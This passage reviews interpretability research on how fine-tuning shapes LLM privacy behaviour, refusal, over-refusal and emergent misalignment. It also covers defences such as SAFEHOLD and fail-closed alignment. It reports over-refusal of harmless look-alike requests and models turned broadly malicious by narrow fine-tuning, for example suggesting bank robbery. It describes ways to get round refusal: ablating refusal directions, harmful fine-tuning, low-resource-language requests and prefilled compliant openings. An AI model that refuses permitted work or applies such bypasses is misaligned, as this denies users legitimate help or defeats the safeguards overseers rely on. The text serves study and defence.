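Goel and colleagues compared the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after the helpful training. (They call the starting model the "base model", but it is a chat model.) For each model, they computed a privacy direction by subtracting the average activation for leaky responses from the average for safe ones across 50 PrivacyLens scenarios. The two directions diverged sharply in layers 25 to 30, and in the last layer they were roughly opposite (cosine −0.75). A direction for commonsense questions, computed the same way, stayed closely aligned between the two models at every layer.

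Goel and colleagues interpret this to mean that fine-tuning overwrites privacy norms but leaves general abilities intact. But they built the direction from safe and leaky responses, so it may partly represent which response the model prefers. This is especially likely in the last layer, whose activations determine the next token.

For example, suppose that one coordinate represents which response keeps the secret and another represents which response the model favours. The privacy direction is (1, 2) before fine-tuning and (1, −4) afterwards. Its cosine is then −0.76, close to the measured value, although the model still represents which response keeps the secret exactly as before:

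cosine = (1×1 + 2×(−4)) / (√5 × √17) = −7/9.2 = −0.76

The location of the change fits this explanation. Goel and colleagues also converted each layer's activations into predictions about the model's answer. The original model showed a clear preference for the safe option only near the output. The fine-tuned model never developed that preference and ended up favouring the leaky option. If fine-tuning had erased what the model had learned about privacy, one might expect changes in earlier layers, where the model processes who is involved and what they should know.

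A model can also learn to apply privacy norms in some conversations and ignore them in others. Goel and colleagues trained models on helpful responses when the prompt began with a trigger word and on control responses when it didn't. On PrivacyLens, these models leaked more private information when the trigger was present but behaved normally without it. So they must have kept some ability to recognise what was private, though the control examples in their training may have helped to preserve it.

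The privacy collapse may therefore be feature drift, in which the model still represents the norm but no longer follows it in its outputs. A good test would be to train a probe on the middle layers before the fine-tuning to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable disclosures, then apply it afterwards. Even a clear result wouldn't show where the norm came from, because the starting model had already been through safety fine-tuning.

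### Training a model to respect contextual integrity

Testing the origin of privacy norms would require looking inside a model before and after training that improves its privacy behaviour. Such training exists. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, used 590 synthetic examples, each with some information that a task requires and some that the model should withhold. To book a restaurant for a private event, for instance, an assistant needs to give a name, a date and the number of guests, but not the user's finances or medical history. The model reasons about what is appropriate before it answers, and a simple rule scores the answer:

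R = (share of required items included) − (share of restricted items included)

An answer that includes all three required items and one of the two restricted ones scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A perfect answer scores 1, an answer in the wrong format scores −1, and a refusal that includes nothing scores 0. In safety fine-tuning, by contrast, refusing a harmful request is usually the right answer. Strengthening a general refusal direction wouldn't earn a model a good score on this task, because the model has to include the required items and leave out the restricted ones in the same response.

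The training worked reasonably well. Qwen2.5-7B left out everything restricted in 75.0% of test answers, up from 46.9% before training, and included everything required in 67.2%, up from 62.5%. Mistral-7B left out everything restricted in 89.1%, up from 38.8%, and included everything required in 82.8%, up from 67.3%.

The improvement also carried over to PrivacyLens, which has much longer contexts and centres on tool use. Privacy training reduced the share of Qwen2.5-7B's helpful responses that leaked private information from 52.4% to 33.9%. Without that training, a prompt telling the model to reason about contextual integrity lowered the share to 45.7%. Prompting alone therefore achieved about a third of the improvement (6.7 of 18.5 points), and that third must have come from abilities the model had before the privacy training.

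Lan and colleagues assume that models already know a lot about private information and need to learn to reason with it, which is close to the reuse view. The prompt result supports this assumption, and the small number of examples supports it more weakly. But the starting models had already been through instruction tuning, so they may have learned the relevant norms there rather than in pretraining. The study also measured only behaviour, so the other two-thirds of the improvement could come from using old representations more reliably or from building new ones.

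PrivacyAlign, by Tamber and colleagues, is another recent method of this kind. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that serve several users, says that it trains a model by reinforcement learning on scenarios that people have labelled for leaks and for missing information. Tamber and colleagues have released a trained model with 4 billion parameters, so other researchers could examine its activations.

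No published study appears to compare a model's privacy representations before and after privacy fine-tuning, so the privacy half of the question is largely untested. A good experiment would use scenarios like the one with the doctor and the bank, where neither the information nor the recipient alone determines whether sharing is appropriate. Researchers could train a probe on some combinations of information and recipient in the base model, test it on combinations it hasn't seen, and repeat this after instruction tuning and again after privacy fine-tuning. If the probe already worked in the base model, and steering the fine-tuned model along the probe's direction changed what that model disclosed, that would be good evidence that privacy fine-tuning reuses a norm learned in pretraining.

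## Whether the behaviour extends to inputs the training did not cover

Safety data can include only a small share of the sensitive inputs a model will receive. On the reuse view, pretraining gives the model features for broad concepts such as harm, and fine-tuning attaches refusal to one of those features. Refusal should then extend to every input that activates the feature, including requests on topics and in languages missing from the safety data.

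This argument can fail at several points. The feature might not cover the whole concept. Refusal might depend on only part of what the model recognises. A feature broad enough to catch unfamiliar harmful requests might also be active on harmless ones.

### One refusal direction for many languages

Translating a request changes almost every word but keeps the meaning, which makes it a good test of how broad a feature is. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. They then gave chat models 572 harmful requests in each language. The table shows how often three of the models complied, for six of the languages:

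| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Ablating the English refusal direction sharply raised compliance in every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% in most cases. Adding a direction lowered compliance. In Gemma, the English direction cut it to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

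These models seem to use one refusal mechanism for many languages. Refusal may not have spread from one language to the others, though, because Wang and colleagues tested finished chat models, whose safety data may have included several of these languages. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune a base model on refusals in English alone, then check whether it refuses in other languages.

A shared mechanism also has no effect on a request that fails to activate it. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures outside English to poor separation between the activations for harmful and harmless prompts. They measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when activations lie much closer to their own group than to the other. In Llama, English scored 0.50 and German 0.22, which is consistent with their explanation. But Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, although Llama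 refuses nearly all harmful requests in German and few in Yoruba. The researchers attribute this to compact but poorly separated groups. Either way, the score does not reliably indicate how often the model refuses.

Yoruba was the only language in the study with very few resources for training language models. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, using the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse:

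| Language of the request | No intervention | English direction ablated | Belarusian direction ablated | Tajik direction ablated | Bashkir direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | 93.2% | 33.2% | 5.9% |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% | 71.9% | 43.9% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 92.0% | 84.6% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 89.5% | 88.6% | 72.2% |

The model rarely refuses in Tajik or Bashkir to begin with, so compliance there has little room to rise. Ivanova corrects for this by calculating how much of the remaining refusal each ablation removes:

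Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

A value of 1 means that ablation removed every remaining refusal, and a negative value means that the model refused more than before ablation. The Bashkir direction scores −1.30 on Bashkir requests. Ivanova's conclusion that the Tajik and Bashkir directions don't reliably affect refusal in any language is fair for Bashkir but too strong for Tajik. The Tajik direction scores 0.63 on Belarusian requests by the same formula ((0.719 − 0.247) / (1 − 0.247)) and 0.30 on English ones.

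The weakness of these directions may be little evidence of whether the refusal mechanism is shared. If the model refuses only about 10% of the harmful prompts in a language, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts can't contain much of whatever triggers refusal. Removing the English direction eliminated most of the few refusals in Tajik and Bashkir, which suggests that the same mechanism produced them. Adding it lowered compliance from 92% to 43% in Tajik and from 88% to 41% in Bashkir. The mechanism therefore works in these languages when it is activated, but harmful requests usually don't activate it.

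These results come from one model and from machine translations that no native speaker checked. Every response that isn't a refusal counts as compliance, including any confused answer to a badly translated request.

A model may recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it, as happens with some jailbreaks. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found that probes could still detect harmful requests in languages with a moderate amount of training data, even where models often answered them. In these cases the model represents the harm, but refusal doesn't depend strongly enough on that representation. The same thing may be happening when OLMo-3's refusals don't draw on most of its moral knowledge, or when a model that can judge a disclosure improper still makes it in a role-play.

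### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

If refusal did follow a broad harm feature everywhere, the model would over-refuse, meaning it would reject some harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The usual example, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) also uses, is a question about how to kill a Python process. The word "kill" appears in a great deal of text about violence, so a feature learned from such text could easily be active here. The reuse view therefore predicts some over-refusal.

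But the safety data can also lead models to refuse harmless queries. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the words that directly express harm from harmful training examples. For instance, a request for a detailed guide to robbing a bank might become just a request for a detailed guide. In the models' activations, the harmless queries they refused were closer to these leftover phrases than the ones they answered were. So fine-tuning may attach refusal partly to the phrasing of the safety data, as one would expect if it built its own detector for those examples. This evidence is only correlational, though, and both causes could contribute.

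Models can still refuse harmless requests that look like harmful ones, even when the safety data labels these look-alikes correctly. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to the updates that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, which also push it towards refusing the look-alikes and can outweigh the examples that teach it to answer them. The paper proposes removing the part that the two kinds of update share from the look-alikes' updates, and training the model to represent the two kinds of request further apart. This reportedly reduces over-refusal without making the model less safe, so fine-tuning can apparently teach a better boundary between harmful and harmless requests than the model would otherwise learn.

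In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) asked whether over-refusal uses the same direction as ordinary refusal. They gave the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B harmless tasks that involve harmful text, such as analysing the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" or translating a question about making chlorine gas. They computed one direction from refused harmful requests and another from refused harmless tasks, each time subtracting the average for harmless prompts that the model answered. The cosine between the two directions was 0.41. The over-refusal direction also changed from task to task, and over-refused prompts lay close to answered prompts for the same task.

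Ablating the direction for harmful requests cut correct refusals from 68% to 20%, with a smaller drop in over-refusals. Adjusting the activations separately for each task removed the over-refusals with less damage to correct refusals. Maskey and colleagues conclude that no single direction can fix over-refusal. However, the directions for the two kinds of refusal may differ partly because of prompt format, since the harmful requests were mostly direct instructions and the harmless ones followed fixed task templates.

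### Eleven directions and one control

Joad and colleagues also included over-refusal among the 11 kinds of refusal they compared, and in Gemma-2-9B it looks much closer to ordinary refusal. The over-refusal direction has a cosine of 0.72 with the direction for requests to help with crimes, but −0.06 with the direction for incomplete requests. Their over-refused prompts were requests with alarming wording, like the Python question, rather than tasks applied to harmful text, which may explain part of the difference from Maskey and colleagues' result.

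To see what each direction controls, Joad and colleagues put together 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the model normally refuses half of each group. They then steered strongly along each direction or ablated it. The table gives the refusal rates in Gemma for four of the directions:

| Direction | Steered: harmful prompts refused | Steered: harmless prompts refused | Ablated: harmful prompts refused | Ablated: harmless prompts refused |
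|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Over-refusal | 100% | 98% | 4% | 0% |
| Incomplete requests | 98% | 88% | 34% | 0% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 100% | 97% | 45% | 0% |

Steering with the different directions mainly changes how the model words its refusals. The direction for requests that treat the model as human makes it stress that it isn't, and the direction for incomplete requests makes it curt and confused. At one layer, all 11 kinds of refusal share 517 of the 1,000 features most associated with each. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control, which fits a shared mechanism with many inputs.

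This control doesn't make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Steering raises the refusal rates for both, so Gemma handles between 50% and 55% of prompts correctly, compared with 50% without steering.

The ablation results fit the idea of a single control less well. In Gemma, ablating the direction for requests that treat the model as human removed every over-refusal and left most of the correct refusals in place, so the model handled 72% of the prompts correctly. Perhaps this direction overlaps only slightly with the refusal signal, and ablating it weakens that signal just enough to stop borderline refusals. But ablating the corresponding direction in Llama-3.1-8B also removed every over-refusal, whereas ablating Llama's safety direction left it refusing 35% of the harmless prompts. That difference is hard to explain with only one signal, so some over-refusals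 may depend on a separate part of the mechanism.

### Bad advice about cars and broader misbehaviour

Fine-tuning that reuses a broad feature can also spread unwanted behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models on coding requests answered with insecure code. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't occur with secure code, or when the training data presented the insecure code as educational. The insecure code alone therefore isn't enough to cause the effect, which seems to depend on the sort of character the examples suggest, one who would hand over insecure code without saying so.

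In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned the model on either correct or incorrect answers. Incorrect answers in any area made the model broadly misaligned, but correct answers didn't. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the cause can't simply be a loss of safety training.

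The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after the harmful fine-tuning and took the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most. They steered with each feature and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed such answers. Several of the other features represent sarcasm.

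Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to the fact that bad advice is more likely to come from a bad character, so making that character more active helps the model predict the training answers and brings out the character's other habits. The behaviour also spread when they trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad answers. A reward is a single number and carries very little information about how to be malicious, which makes it more likely that the model already had a representation of such a character.

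The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model's answers still showed no misalignment. Misaligned answers did not appear until 25% to 75% of the examples were bad, depending on the area. Training on correct examples also affected behaviour outside their subject. A model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.5% of the time after 35 training steps on correct health advice.

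Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated much of this on four open chat models. They fine-tuned each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Harmless advice in the same areas produced misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time. The table compares the effect of the harmful advice with that of steering the harmless-advice models along a single feature:

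| Model | Misaligned answers after harmful fine-tuning | Misaligned answers when steering with the strongest feature |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.9% to 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% to 26.7% | 16.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.7% to 27.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.4% to 35.0% | 62.1% |

Only about a fifth of the features selected for their apparent meaning could cause misalignment, but random features from the same lists almost never did. The harmful fine-tuning also made features for refusal, safety and the assistant's identity less active. Turning one such feature back up in Llama cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%.

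This is stronger evidence for reuse than the work on rebuilding the refusal direction. In both studies, the feature produced the behaviour in a model that hadn't had the harmful fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning can't have created the feature. Both studies could still have missed new features because they only looked for changes in old ones, as Vetter and colleagues acknowledge. Whether the features come from pretraining is less certain, because all these models had already been through chat training. The strongest feature in Gemma 3 responds to attempts to turn an assistant evil, which sounds like something a model might learn from chat data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also points out that similar directions in separately fine-tuned models don't establish that the same components produce the behaviour.

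Vetter and colleagues also looked for text that activates these features. The models' pretraining data is undisclosed, so they searched a million web pages instead. They found many stories about villains and domination, and a good deal of mockery. But when they fine-tuned models on such pages, reformatted as answers, at most 4.6% of a model's answers were misaligned, and about a third of that model's output was incoherent. Synthetic questions and answers based on the same pages produced 10.8% misaligned answers, with only 5% incoherent. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the assistant's role, which would be rewiring in the terms of the earlier toy example. They also suggest that text written as an assistant's answers does this more efficiently.

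### How far a feature reaches and where its boundary lies

Emergent misalignment confirms that behaviour attached to an old feature can spread far beyond the training examples. Whether it spreads to the right inputs is a separate matter. Suppose that a model refuses whenever a harm feature exceeds a threshold of 5:

| Request | Strength of the harm feature | Should the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|
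| How to kill a person, in English | 8 | yes |
| How to kill a Python process, in English | 3 | no |
| How to kill a person, in Bashkir | 2 | yes |

With this threshold, the model handles both English requests correctly but answers the harmful Bashkir one. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 would catch the Bashkir request, but the model would then refuse the harmless Python question too. No threshold works for all three, because the Python question activates the feature more strongly than the Bashkir request. Steering along the refusal direction adds about the same amount to the feature's activation on every request, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold. This may be why steering didn't improve Gemma's accuracy much.

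To get all three right, the model must either respond more strongly to Bashkir or use some other information, such as whether the thing to be killed is alive. It probably has that information from pretraining, but fine-tuning still has to make refusal depend on it. If fine-tuning reuses what the model learned in pretraining, we should therefore expect refusal to extend to inputs the safety data never covered, and we can predict roughly which ones, but they may not be the inputs a developer would have chosen.

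How far the behaviour spreads also depends on the kind of feature it is attached to. A harm feature describes the request, so each new request has to activate it. Many of the features behind emergent misalignment seem to represent properties that hold over long stretches of text, such as who is speaking. Once fine-tuning has strengthened such a feature, it can affect the answer to almost any question, which may be why a model trained to give bad advice about cars so easily gives bad advice about money too. Caution attached to the Assistant's character might spread just as widely, but it wouldn't alone help the model distinguish a request about killing a person from one about killing a Python process.

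## Whether the behaviour survives further training

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a chat model again after safety fine-tuning, perhaps to write code or answer support questions. If safety fine-tuning only changes when old features activate, later training might undo that change. In the earlier toy example, amplification raised the harm-to-refusal connection from 0.04 to 0.8. Training on examples in which the assistant answers everything would lower it again, and the model wouldn't have to learn anything new to start complying with harmful requests.

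A rival argument is that a model might still recognise harm after it stops refusing. It learns to recognise harm from a vast amount of text and needs that knowledge for other tasks, such as following the plot of a crime novel, so a short round of fine-tuning probably wouldn't remove it. Developers could then use that knowledge to detect harmful requests or restore refusal. Both arguments could be right, since the harm feature in the toy example stays at 5 whatever happens to the connection.

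### Appropriate data in the wrong context

Later training can change a model's behaviour for the worse even if every example in it is appropriate. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned models on behaviour that is fine in one setting and tested them in a related setting where it isn't. They built three such pairs:

- For privacy, the training data recommends keeping or sharing data where that is right, such as research data that others need to reproduce a study. The test questions concern data such as a mobile app's user records.
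- For gender equality, the training data is about farming and animal breeding, where selecting by sex is normal. The test questions are about people, for example at work.
- For physical safety, the training data describes dangerous acts factually, such as animals jumping from high cliffs in a documentary. The test questions ask about human safety.

Each pair had 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions. Another language model judged the answers, and the table gives the share it rated as misaligned before and after fine-tuning:

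| Chat model | Privacy | Gender equality | Physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.0% → 11.9% | 0.6% → 34.4% | 6.9% → 18.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.2% → 15.3% | 1.6% → 29.2% | 6.3% → 17.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.4% → 31.2% | 3.0% → 43.6% | 25.8% → 31.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.2% → 28.2% | 3.4% → 51.1% | 20.9% → 27.2% |

The effect is smaller on physical safety than on privacy, mainly because of the Llama models, which already gave misaligned answers to more than a fifth of the physical safety questions. In the Qwen models, the two effects are closer in size.

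This damage was narrow, unlike the emergent misalignment that followed training on bad car advice. Scores on three general alignment tests barely changed, and the directions behind the misaligned answers were nearly orthogonal between settings.

Bakman and colleagues trace the effect to how the model represented the questions before the extra training. (They call this starting model the "base model", but it is a chat model.) It represented the training and test questions very similarly. If a layer multiplies an activation h by a weight matrix W, changing the weights by ΔW shifts the output by

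h(W + ΔW) − hW = hΔW

so similar activations shift in similar ways. When the researchers added the average shift from the training questions to the starting model's activations on the test questions, it gave many more misaligned answers than when they added a random vector. They also repeated the fine-tuning while making the training questions' activations less like those of the test questions, and this reduced misalignment in most cases. But the models also learned the training data less well (a loss of 1.32, against 0.94 normally), which could account for some of the improvement.

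The similarity that lets a behaviour extend to unfamiliar inputs can therefore also let later training damage the behaviour on those inputs. In most cases, adding a few good answers from the test setting to the prompt almost eliminated the misalignment, so the old behaviour may still be recoverable. The models could apparently still answer well, though they may partly have imitated the examples.

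Repairing the damage through training was harder. Adding as many as 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably help with privacy, but 50 examples from the privacy setting brought misalignment back to its starting level. Bakman and colleagues speculate that the privacy collapse Goel and colleagues found after training on helpful responses is a special case of context confusion.

The test questions deliberately mirrored the training questions, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice. But the problem also occurs with data that isn't artificial. Models fine-tuned on 391 examples from an existing dataset, all involving a choice between options such as vehicles, answered questions about fairness between groups worse than models fine-tuned on 391 random examples from the same dataset.

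### Recognition after refusal is lost

Training on harmful examples is a harsher test. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models then complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests in a cybersecurity benchmark. Yet linear probes on their late layers still separated harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC above 0.97, about as well as before the harmful training.

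This shows that the information is still there, but not that it takes the same form, because Tian and colleagues trained a new probe for each version of each model, as they point out. They also compared the harmfulness direction before and after the harmful training in five models, and found that it had turned by 54 degrees on average. At that angle, only about a third of the new direction's squared length lies along the old one.

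Zhao and colleagues found less change. They fine-tuned chat models on 50 to 400 harmful examples and measured the harmfulness score described earlier, at the last token of the request. The models began to accept harmful requests that weren't in the training data, but the score for those requests hardly changed. The choice of token may explain some of the disagreement, because Tian and colleagues' probes used the last token of the whole prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly information about refusal. The training data also differed, since Zhao and colleagues used harmful answers that the model itself had generated, which may change its representations less than answers from other sources.

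Tian and colleagues cite two other studies to support the distinction between recognising harm and refusing. Chu, Sun and Weng (*From Detection to Refusal*, 2026) describe a circuit in which some attention heads (components that move information between tokens) detect harm, others produce the refusal, and a set of neurons links the two. Suppressing the detection heads disrupted refusal. Yeo and colleagues (2025) found separate sparse autoencoder features for harm and refusal, and Zhao and colleagues note that these harm features often correspond to dangerous words in the prompt. These studies support the distinction but are not evidence that recognition survives further training.

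Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, ran a stricter test by training a probe on the original chat model and applying it unchanged after the harmful fine-tuning. Across six models, each fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.995. Base models without safety training separated the same prompts almost as well as their chat versions (0.907 to 0.944, against 0.946 to 0.976). They conclude that what survives the fine-tuning comes from pretraining.

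This is the most direct support for the rival argument, though the probe's task may not require much understanding of harm, since a classifier that used only which words were in the prompt reached about 0.84. The comparison also provides little evidence about any harm representations that safety fine-tuning added, because a probe could succeed without them.

### Detecting harm and restoring refusal

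A surviving representation can be useful even if the model no longer acts on it. Zhao and colleagues turned their harmfulness score into a detector called Latent Guard, which averages the score over all layers and flags a request if the result is positive. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text. On persuasive jailbreaks that had worked against Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75.0% of the time and Llama Guard 17.8%. On jailbreaks that used elaborate prompt templates, Latent Guard was right 53.5% of the time and Llama Guard 91.4%.

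Harmful fine-tuning barely changed Latent Guard's score on harmful requests, so Zhao and colleagues argue that Latent Guard can withstand it. A full test would also track the score on harmless requests, since a detector that flags everything is useless.

Lee and colleagues' results show why a detector might fail even if the model still recognises harmful requests. Suppose a probe gives two harmless requests scores of 1 and 2 and two harmful requests scores of 5 and 6, and the detector flags anything above 3.5. If further training lowers every score by 3, the harmful requests still score higher than the harmless ones, so the AUROC is still a perfect 1. But all four scores are now below 3.5, so the detector flags neither harmful request.

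With its original threshold, the unchanged probe was at most 60% accurate in 49 of 72 measurements. Resetting the threshold using only harmless prompts gave accuracies from 45% to 97%. Flagging every prompt would have scored 67%, because the test set had 200 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones.

Lee and colleagues could also restore refusal, at least in the laboratory. They ran the original and damaged models on the same text and copied the original's activations into the damaged model at one layer. Copying at an early layer did little, but from a certain depth onwards the damaged model refused again. Its later layers could therefore still produce a refusal if they received the right activations. This fits the idea that harmful fine-tuning breaks the link between recognition and refusal and leaves both ends usable. (Zhao and colleagues report that the refusal representation also changed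 little in their experiment, which would put the break later in the model.)

As a defence, Lee and colleagues froze the layers up to the depth where the link was known to break, but after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, all six models still refused almost nothing. In Llama-3.1-8B, the depth at which copied activations restored refusal moved from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28, so fine-tuning had broken the link somewhere else. Freezing helped when only a few harmful examples were mixed into ordinary data, so it may protect against accidents better than against a determined adversary.

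### Keeping the refusal in place during training

SAFEHOLD, the defence that Tian and colleagues propose, protects the model's behaviour instead of particular layers. It is for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. Before training starts, the company picks eight harmful prompts and writes one standard refusal. Every training step then minimises

L = L_data + 0.6 × L_first + 1.0 × L_refusal

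L_data is the ordinary loss on the customer's data. L_first measures how far the model's predictions for the first token of its replies to the eight prompts have moved from the original model's. L_refusal is high when the model assigns a low probability to the whole standard refusal.

The term for the whole refusal is there because a model can begin to refuse and then comply. Tian and colleagues looked at 32 harmful requests for which the model's probability of opening with a refusal was above 0.9 after one round of harmful fine-tuning. In 22 of them, the reply went on to give harmful content.

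They tested SAFEHOLD on five models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 300 harmful training examples. The table gives averages over the models, including LiSA, the most effective of five earlier defences at reducing harmful answers:

| Model | Harmful code requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 52.03% | 4.34% | 41.95% |
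| Harmful fine-tuning, no defence | 95.08% | 58.95% | 38.17% |
| Harmful fine-tuning with LiSA | 47.37% | 10.76% | 34.76% |
| Harmful fine-tuning with SAFEHOLD | 23.05% | 2.73% | 48.41% |

With SAFEHOLD, the models ended up safer on average than before the harmful training. Both safety terms contributed. Attack success was still 71.91% with only the first-token term and 43.34% with only the refusal term.

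Eight prompts can't teach a model what counts as harmful, so its refusals of hundreds of other requests must rely on an ability to recognise harm that it already had. That fits reuse, though the ability could have come from pretraining or from the original safety fine-tuning. The undefended models answered nearly all the harmful requests but refused more than half of the harmless ones, which were worded to resemble harmful requests. Harmful fine-tuning evidently preserved their ability to refuse but seems to have left them applying it to the wrong requests.

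The SAFEHOLD defence may be fragile. Halving the weight on L_refusal raised average attack success to about 49%, and doubling the weight raised attack success to about 38%. The main results also come from a single set of harmful examples. Lee and colleagues found that another repair, which removes the largest components of the weight change, worked on four models but failed on Llama-3.1-8B against an adversary who knew about the repair. SAFEHOLD would need a similar test.

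Tian and colleagues also report that harmful fine-tuning reduced the activity of 44% to 55% of the neurons associated with harm. They describe this as extensive suppression, but about half would have become less active if training had moved each neuron's activity up or down at random.

### Training several refusal directions

SAFEHOLD preserves whatever refusal mechanism the model has. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, try to build a more robust one. They call current models fail-open because disabling one refusal direction is often enough to make a model comply. A fail-closed model would keep refusing when part of its refusal mechanism fails.

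The method finds a direction that controls refusal, ablates it, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests without it. It then finds another direction, ablates both, and trains again, repeating this for up to ten rounds. A second loss keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

Jailbreak attacks on Coalson and Hong's models succeeded 1.6% of the time on average across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% for four other defences. The difference from the best of these defences wasn't statistically significant, but Coalson and Hong's models answered a larger share of harmless requests (88.5%, against 77.6%).

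To count how many directions still mattered in the final models, they added each one separately to the activations on harmless prompts and measured how often the model still complied:

| Model | Directions that cut compliance below 80% | Below 50% | Below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemma2-2B | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemma2-9B | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Four to six directions remained causally active in each model by the 80% criterion. This criterion is lenient, because a direction counts if it makes the model refuse just over a fifth of harmless prompts. The count may also overstate the number of separate mechanisms, since quite different directions can trigger the same refusals.

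The ablation test is more convincing. When Coalson and Hong ablated all ten directions together in the fail-closed Llama3-8B, attack success rose only from 0% to 1%. In a version trained by ablating one direction at a time, it rose to 97%. The fail-closed model must therefore have some way of refusing that lies outside all ten directions, which Coalson and Hong suggest may be nonlinear. But the same model gave harmful answers more than 80% of the time when the reply already began with a compliant phrase.

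Coalson and Hong tested jailbreaks and ablation, not further fine-tuning, and a refusal behaviour that survives the first two may not survive the third. Suppose a model has three refusal features, each connected with a strength of 0.8 to a harm feature with an activation of 5, and the model refuses when the refusal features sum to at least 3. Each refusal feature contributes 4, so the model still refuses after any two are ablated. Fine-tuning, however, can weaken all three connections at once. If each falls to 0.1, the sum is only 1.5 and the model complies. Lee and colleagues' freezing experiment gives some reason to expect this, because training broke the link elsewhere when the usual place was unavailable. Building several refusal directions into a model and then repeating the harmful fine-tuning would show whether the refusals survive.

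### What to check after fine-tuning

Developers usually check whether a fine-tuned model has learned its new task. That isn't enough, because if only a small share of the data is harmful, *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) warns, the model can lose its safety behaviour and still do the task well. Tests of recognition and tests of behaviour catch different problems:

| Check | What it tests | What it can miss |
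|---|---|---|
| Train a new harm probe on the fine-tuned model | Whether information about harm is still present | Whether the model uses it |
| Apply the old probe with its old threshold | Whether an existing detector still works | Whether the model refuses |
| Measure the probability that a reply opens with a refusal | Whether the model starts to refuse | Harmful content later in the reply |
| Read complete replies to harmful requests | Whether the model refuses those requests | Unfamiliar requests, and refusals of harmless ones |
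| Read complete replies in settings that resemble the new training data | Context confusion | Settings nobody thought to test |

A model can pass a recognition test and still behave unsafely. Tian and colleagues' models complied with almost every harmful request, even though a probe for recognition was nearly perfect. A good refusal rate doesn't establish recognition either, because a model could pass a test made up of harmful requests by refusing everything or by relying on familiar wording. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones can expose the first problem, and paraphrases can expose the second.

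The results of behaviour tests also depend on what the tests count. Lee and colleagues compared a measure based on refusal phrases with a classifier of unsafe content, and the results differed for 9,653 of 91,090 replies. In 92% of these, the classifier rated the reply safe even though it contained no recognisable refusal. Refusals and harmful content therefore need separate measurements.

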